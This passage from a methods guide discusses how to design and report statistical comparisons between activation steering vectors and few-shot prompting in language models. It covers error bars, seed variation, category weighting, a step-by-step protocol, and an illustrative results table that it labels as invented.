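Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down the categories, the tasks in each and the expected direction of any reversal before they run the comparison. Dong and colleagues come close to doing this, since four of their categories come from earlier work and the fifth, bijection, tests a prediction of their theory. However, they did not predict the vector's lead on linguistic tasks.

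A second model provides a further check, with the categories now fixed by the first. On Pythia-12B, the 0-shot vector and the 2-shot prompt compare as follows:

| Category | Gap on LLaMA 13B | Gap on Pythia-12B | SE on Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −10.0 | −7.0 | 2.0 |
| Algorithmic | +1.1 | +2.6 | 0.6 |
| Translation | −2.1 | +1.3 | 0.9 |
| Linguistic | +8.4 | +1.4 | 0.9 |
| Bijection | −5.8 | −8.5 | 1.1 |

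Q is about 100, and the smaller Gail–Simon sum is 23, so there is a real reversal on Pythia too. As on LLaMA 13B, the vector does worse on knowledge and bijection tasks, but its large lead on linguistic tasks shrinks to 1.4 points, which could be noise, and its clearest win is now on algorithmic tasks. The linguistic gaps on the two models differ by more than five standard errors, so the vector's 8-point advantage on word forms is a finding about LLaMA 13B.

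## How to design and report a small comparison

Recent steering papers differ widely in how they report run-to-run variation. Some give an interval for every task, based on many repeats of the whole procedure, while others include only one sentence about seeds, below a table.

### What four recent papers redraw and report

In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) computed steering vectors from a model's own right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested three open models on 18 tasks, with 15 trials per task. For each trial, they reshuffled the dataset into new questions for extracting, tuning and testing the vector. They reported a 95% interval and a paired t-test for every task, so readers can see the spread for each one.

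Repeating an experiment with just three seeds can correct a false impression from a single run. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave models English demonstrations followed by a question in another language, and added a vector that shifts the activations from English toward that language. For one model and one set of translated math problems, they repeated the experiment with three seeds, each with new demonstrations and new questions for computing the vector. In their main run, steering lowered accuracy in only one of 12 languages, Spanish, where it fell from 77.4% to 76.2%, a difference of one question out of 84. Averaged over the three seeds, steering raised accuracy in Spanish by 4 points.

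*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests CAM-Steer, a method that combines separate steering directions for seven kinds of harmful request. The examples used to compute the directions change across the three seeds, but the test prompts stay the same. Across seeds, the overall rate of safe responses has a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points, depending on the model. The standard deviation reaches 3.3 points on prompts that combine four kinds of harm. Only 28 prompts combine five kinds, so the choice of prompts alone gives the rate on them a standard error of about 5 points.

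These seed results cover CAM-Steer but none of the nine methods compared with it, so categories with close scores are hard to judge. On privacy prompts with Llama, for example, contrastive activation addition scores 94% and CAM-Steer 92%, a gap of four prompts out of 200.

*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) estimates how one training step on a few examples would change a model's activations, then applies that change without training the model. It uses one random set of examples for all test questions. A note below the main table reports a standard deviation under 0.02 "for all cases" over three seeds, but the note doesn't explain what changed between seeds. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 2%, which suggests single runs on 50 questions. If so, a standard deviation that small means only one or two answers could differ between seeds. New examples would normally change more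 answers than that, so all three seeds may have used the same examples.

| Paper | What each run redraws | Runs | Spread by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Chen | extraction, tuning and test questions | 15 | interval for each task |
| Kirtane and Huang | demonstrations and questions behind the vector | 3 | SD for each language, on one model |
| Wang and colleagues | examples behind the directions | 3 | SD for each category, for CAM-Steer only |
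| Sharma and Trivedi | unclear from the note | 3 | one upper limit for all tasks |

Four papers are too few to show how common each practice is.

### What readers need to know about an error bar

The NeurIPS conference has authors complete a checklist for each paper. If they report error bars, they should name the source of variation, explain how they calculated the bars, and state whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. A caption for the country-to-capital task could cover all three points: "± is the SD over five runs with new demonstrations and the same 50 countries."

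The direction of a statistical test also needs explaining. Cui and Chen used one-sided tests, which check only whether steering is better. When they compared one type of vector with few-shot prompting on Llama 3.1 8B, ten of the 15 tasks had a p-value of 1.00. Prompting was clearly better on all ten, and the printed intervals exclude zero, but a reader could easily take the p-values to mean that the methods were equally good. Since either method may win, a two-sided test is the better choice.

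Repeated reshuffling of one dataset also makes intervals too narrow. In each of Cui and Chen's trials, a fifth of the questions served as the test set, so 15 trials tested most questions several times. Let M be the number of questions in the dataset and σ² the variance of the difference between two methods from question to question. If each of R trials tests a random fraction f of the dataset, the variance of the average that is visible from the trials is

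$$\frac{(1-f)\,\sigma^2}{R f M} = \frac{0.8\,\sigma^2}{15 \times 0.2 \times M} \approx 0.27\,\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

Using a new dataset of the same size would add another σ²/M to the variance. We can't estimate this addition from the trials because they all use the same M questions. If question noise dominates, the standard error for new questions is therefore √(1.27/0.27), or about 2.2, times the reported one.

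Kirtane and Huang faced a similar problem with languages, and they analyze their average gain of 5.3 points in two ways. A t-test on the 12 language averages implies an interval from 4.3 to 6.3. A bootstrap that resamples languages, seeds and questions gives 3.0 to 7.8, more than twice as wide. The wider interval is safer to report because the t-test treats the languages as independent, even though they all share the same math problems and a favorable set of problems could raise the gain in every language at once.

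### Two weightings of one set of results

Cui and Chen's comparison with prompting also shows why researchers should choose category weights in advance. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vector based on complete questions compares with few-shot prompting as follows, in accuracy points. The standard errors come from the printed intervals and treat the tasks as independent:

| Category | Tasks | Steering minus prompting | SE |
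|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 10 | −9.3 | 0.3 |
| Morality | 3 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Alignment (truthfulness, sycophancy) | 2 | +20.5 | 1.3 |
| Average, tasks weighted equally | 15 | −3.9 | 0.4 |
| Average, categories weighted equally | 15 | +3.1 | 0.6 |

Prompting wins if you weight every task equally, but steering wins if you weight every category equally. Noise is unlikely to explain either result, since the two averages would still be about 5 and 2.5 standard errors from zero if the standard errors were 2.2 times as large.

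Cui and Chen conclude that steering does not consistently beat prompting and recommend using both. That is a fair reading of the table, but a researcher who chose the weights after seeing it could have declared either method the winner.

### A protocol for about 30 tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to compare few-shot prompting with a task vector on 30 word-pair tasks.

1. **Fix the categories and weights.** Before the first run, the researcher writes down which tasks belong to which category, how much each category counts, and where theory predicts a reversal. The plan also names the main comparison, such as a 10-shot prompt against a vector from ten demonstrations.

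2. **Separate the data.** Each run needs demonstrations, tuning questions and test queries that don't overlap, from a pool many times larger than one run's test set. For a small task such as naming capitals, the researcher can instead test every remaining country and draw conclusions only about those.

3. **Share the draws.** In every run, both methods use the same demonstrations and answer the same queries. Yang and colleagues follow part of this rule in their benchmark of 23 steering, prompting and fine-tuning methods, where all methods answer the same evaluation examples for each concept.

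4. **Tune both methods equally.** If the vector gets 16 layers to choose from, the prompt gets 16 orders or sets of demonstrations, scored on the same tuning questions. Each run repeats the search.

5. **Add a meaningless vector.** The researcher puts a random vector of the same length through the same search. Kirtane and Huang did this on their math problems, where accuracy was 61.0% without steering, 62.4% with random vectors and 65.9% with the real ones. Only the last 3.4 points of the 4.9-point gain depend on the vector's direction. Yang and colleagues use a different control, a vector computed after shuffling the labels of the training examples.

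6. **Run a pilot.** Five runs give a first estimate of how much the difference between the methods varies in each category. If the categories vary by similar amounts, the researcher can average their five variances for a steadier estimate. The true standard deviation then probably lies between 0.8 and 1.4 times the estimated one.

7. **Choose the number of runs.** Suppose the pilot gives a standard deviation of 3 points, and a gap of 3 points in a category would matter. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 15 runs, with a 1% significance level because there are five categories to test. The researcher should base this number on the spread alone. Someone who checks the gap after every run and stops once it becomes significant will find too many differences between equally good methods.

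8. **Release every answer.** Each line of the file gives the run, task, query, method, answer and score, and a second file lists the demonstrations and chosen settings. With 15 runs, 30 tasks, 50 queries and two methods, there are 45,000 lines, which is a small file. Other researchers can then apply their own weights or check whether a reversal comes from one odd task. With such a file for the experiments of Dong and colleagues, nobody would have to infer from rounded percentages that their bijection category contained nine tasks.

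### A model results table

These numbers are invented. They show how the main table from such an experiment could look, with accuracies in percent and gaps in points:

| Category | Tasks | Prompt | Vector | Gap | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4 | 84.0 | 80.0 | −4.0 | 0.9 | −5.9 to −2.1 |
| Algorithmic | 6 | 90.0 | 90.8 | +0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 to +2.3 |
| Translation | 6 | 78.6 | 77.6 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −2.7 to +0.7 |
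| Linguistic | 10 | 82.3 | 87.5 | +5.2 | 0.5 | +4.1 to +6.3 |
| Bijection | 4 | 61.4 | 56.4 | −5.0 | 0.9 | −6.9 to −3.1 |
| All, tasks weighted equally | 30 | 80.5 | 81.0 | +0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 to +1.2 |
| All, categories weighted equally | 30 | 79.3 | 78.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −1.5 to −0.1 |

A suitable caption could read, "Gap is vector minus prompt. Each of the 15 runs drew new demonstrations, tuning questions and 50 test queries per task, and both methods used the same draws. We tried 16 settings for each method. SE is the standard deviation of the 15 differences divided by √15, and the intervals use the t distribution."

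The standard errors are for the gaps between the prompt and the vector, because separate error bars for each would not give the uncertainty of a paired difference. For the overall rows, the researcher calculates one weighted gap per run and takes the standard error of those 15 gaps.

An abstract based on this table should report that the vector leads by 5 points on word forms and trails by 4 or 5 on knowledge and two-way mappings. The overall gap is less than a point under either weighting, and its sign depends on the weights. The comparison is undecided on algorithmic and translation tasks, where the intervals are consistent with a lead of about 2 points, so the researcher should not describe the methods as equal there.

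### More runs or more queries

For small models, 15 runs often take a modest amount of computing time. Cui and Chen needed an average of 103 seconds for one run on a benchmark of 4,000 questions. At that speed, 15 runs on each of 18 tasks with three models would take about 23 hours for each type of vector.

Larger models or long answers can make this too expensive, in which case more queries per run may be a better use of the money. Suppose new demonstrations move the difference between the methods by 2 points (a variance of σ_d² = 0.0004 per run) and the methods disagree on 17% of queries (a variance of σ² ≈ 0.17 per query). With 50 queries per run, query noise adds 0.0034 to the variance of a single run, more than eight times as much as the demonstrations add. Doubling the queries cuts the total variance by 45%, nearly as much as the 50% cut from doubling the runs, and doesn't require another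 round of extraction and tuning.

The advantage fades as the number of queries grows. At 425 queries, the two sources contribute equally, and beyond that point more runs help considerably more. If setting up a run costs as much as testing k queries with both methods, the most efficient number of queries per run is

$$N = \sqrt{k\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_d^2}}$$

Searching over 16 settings for each method, with 50 tuning questions per setting, is equivalent to running 800 test queries. The best test set would then have about 580 queries. If setup were equivalent to only 50 queries, the best test set would have about 150. However large the test set is, a researcher needs several runs, because a single draw of demonstrations provides no estimate of σ_d.

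Another way to save money is to run expensive tests on fewer items. Yang and colleagues ran their cheaper benchmarks on all 500 concepts and the more expensive ones on a fixed subset of 50. With few exceptions, they used the same 50 for every method. Using fewer concepts makes the results less precise, but sharing the subset prevents any method from getting an easier set.

### Keeping tables readable

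A main table needs only the category gaps with their standard errors. The results for single tasks can go in an appendix, which keeps the paper readable even with error bars for 30 tasks and several models. Kirtane and Huang similarly give one interval for the average gain in the text and put the standard deviations for each language in an appendix.

A single upper limit for all tasks, like Sharma and Trivedi's, saves even more space. It can work if the paper explains what the seeds changed and the limit is small compared with every gap it discusses, but it hides differences between categories.

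### When one run is enough

Sometimes a gap is so large that repeating the experiment is unnecessary. On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, COLD-Steer's stronger variant averages 84% over seven behaviors when it learns from pairs of good and bad answers, while few-shot prompting averages 56%. The 28-point gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points from the choice of test questions. If new examples also moved each method's score by 5 points on every task, the standard error would rise to about 4.2 points, and the gap would still be more than six times the standard error.

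More seeds would add little here. The steering method used 50 examples, but the prompt contained only ten because 50 did not fit into the model's context window. The prompt also scored lower than the same model without any examples, which averaged 62%. That suggests a fault in the prompt or its format, which would recur with every seed. Reading some of the wrong answers would be more useful than a second run.

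The single run also supports a claim only about the average across behaviors. On questions about survival instinct, COLD-Steer scores 72% and prompting 60%. With 50 questions, this 12-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so a claim about that behavior would need more questions and new draws of examples.
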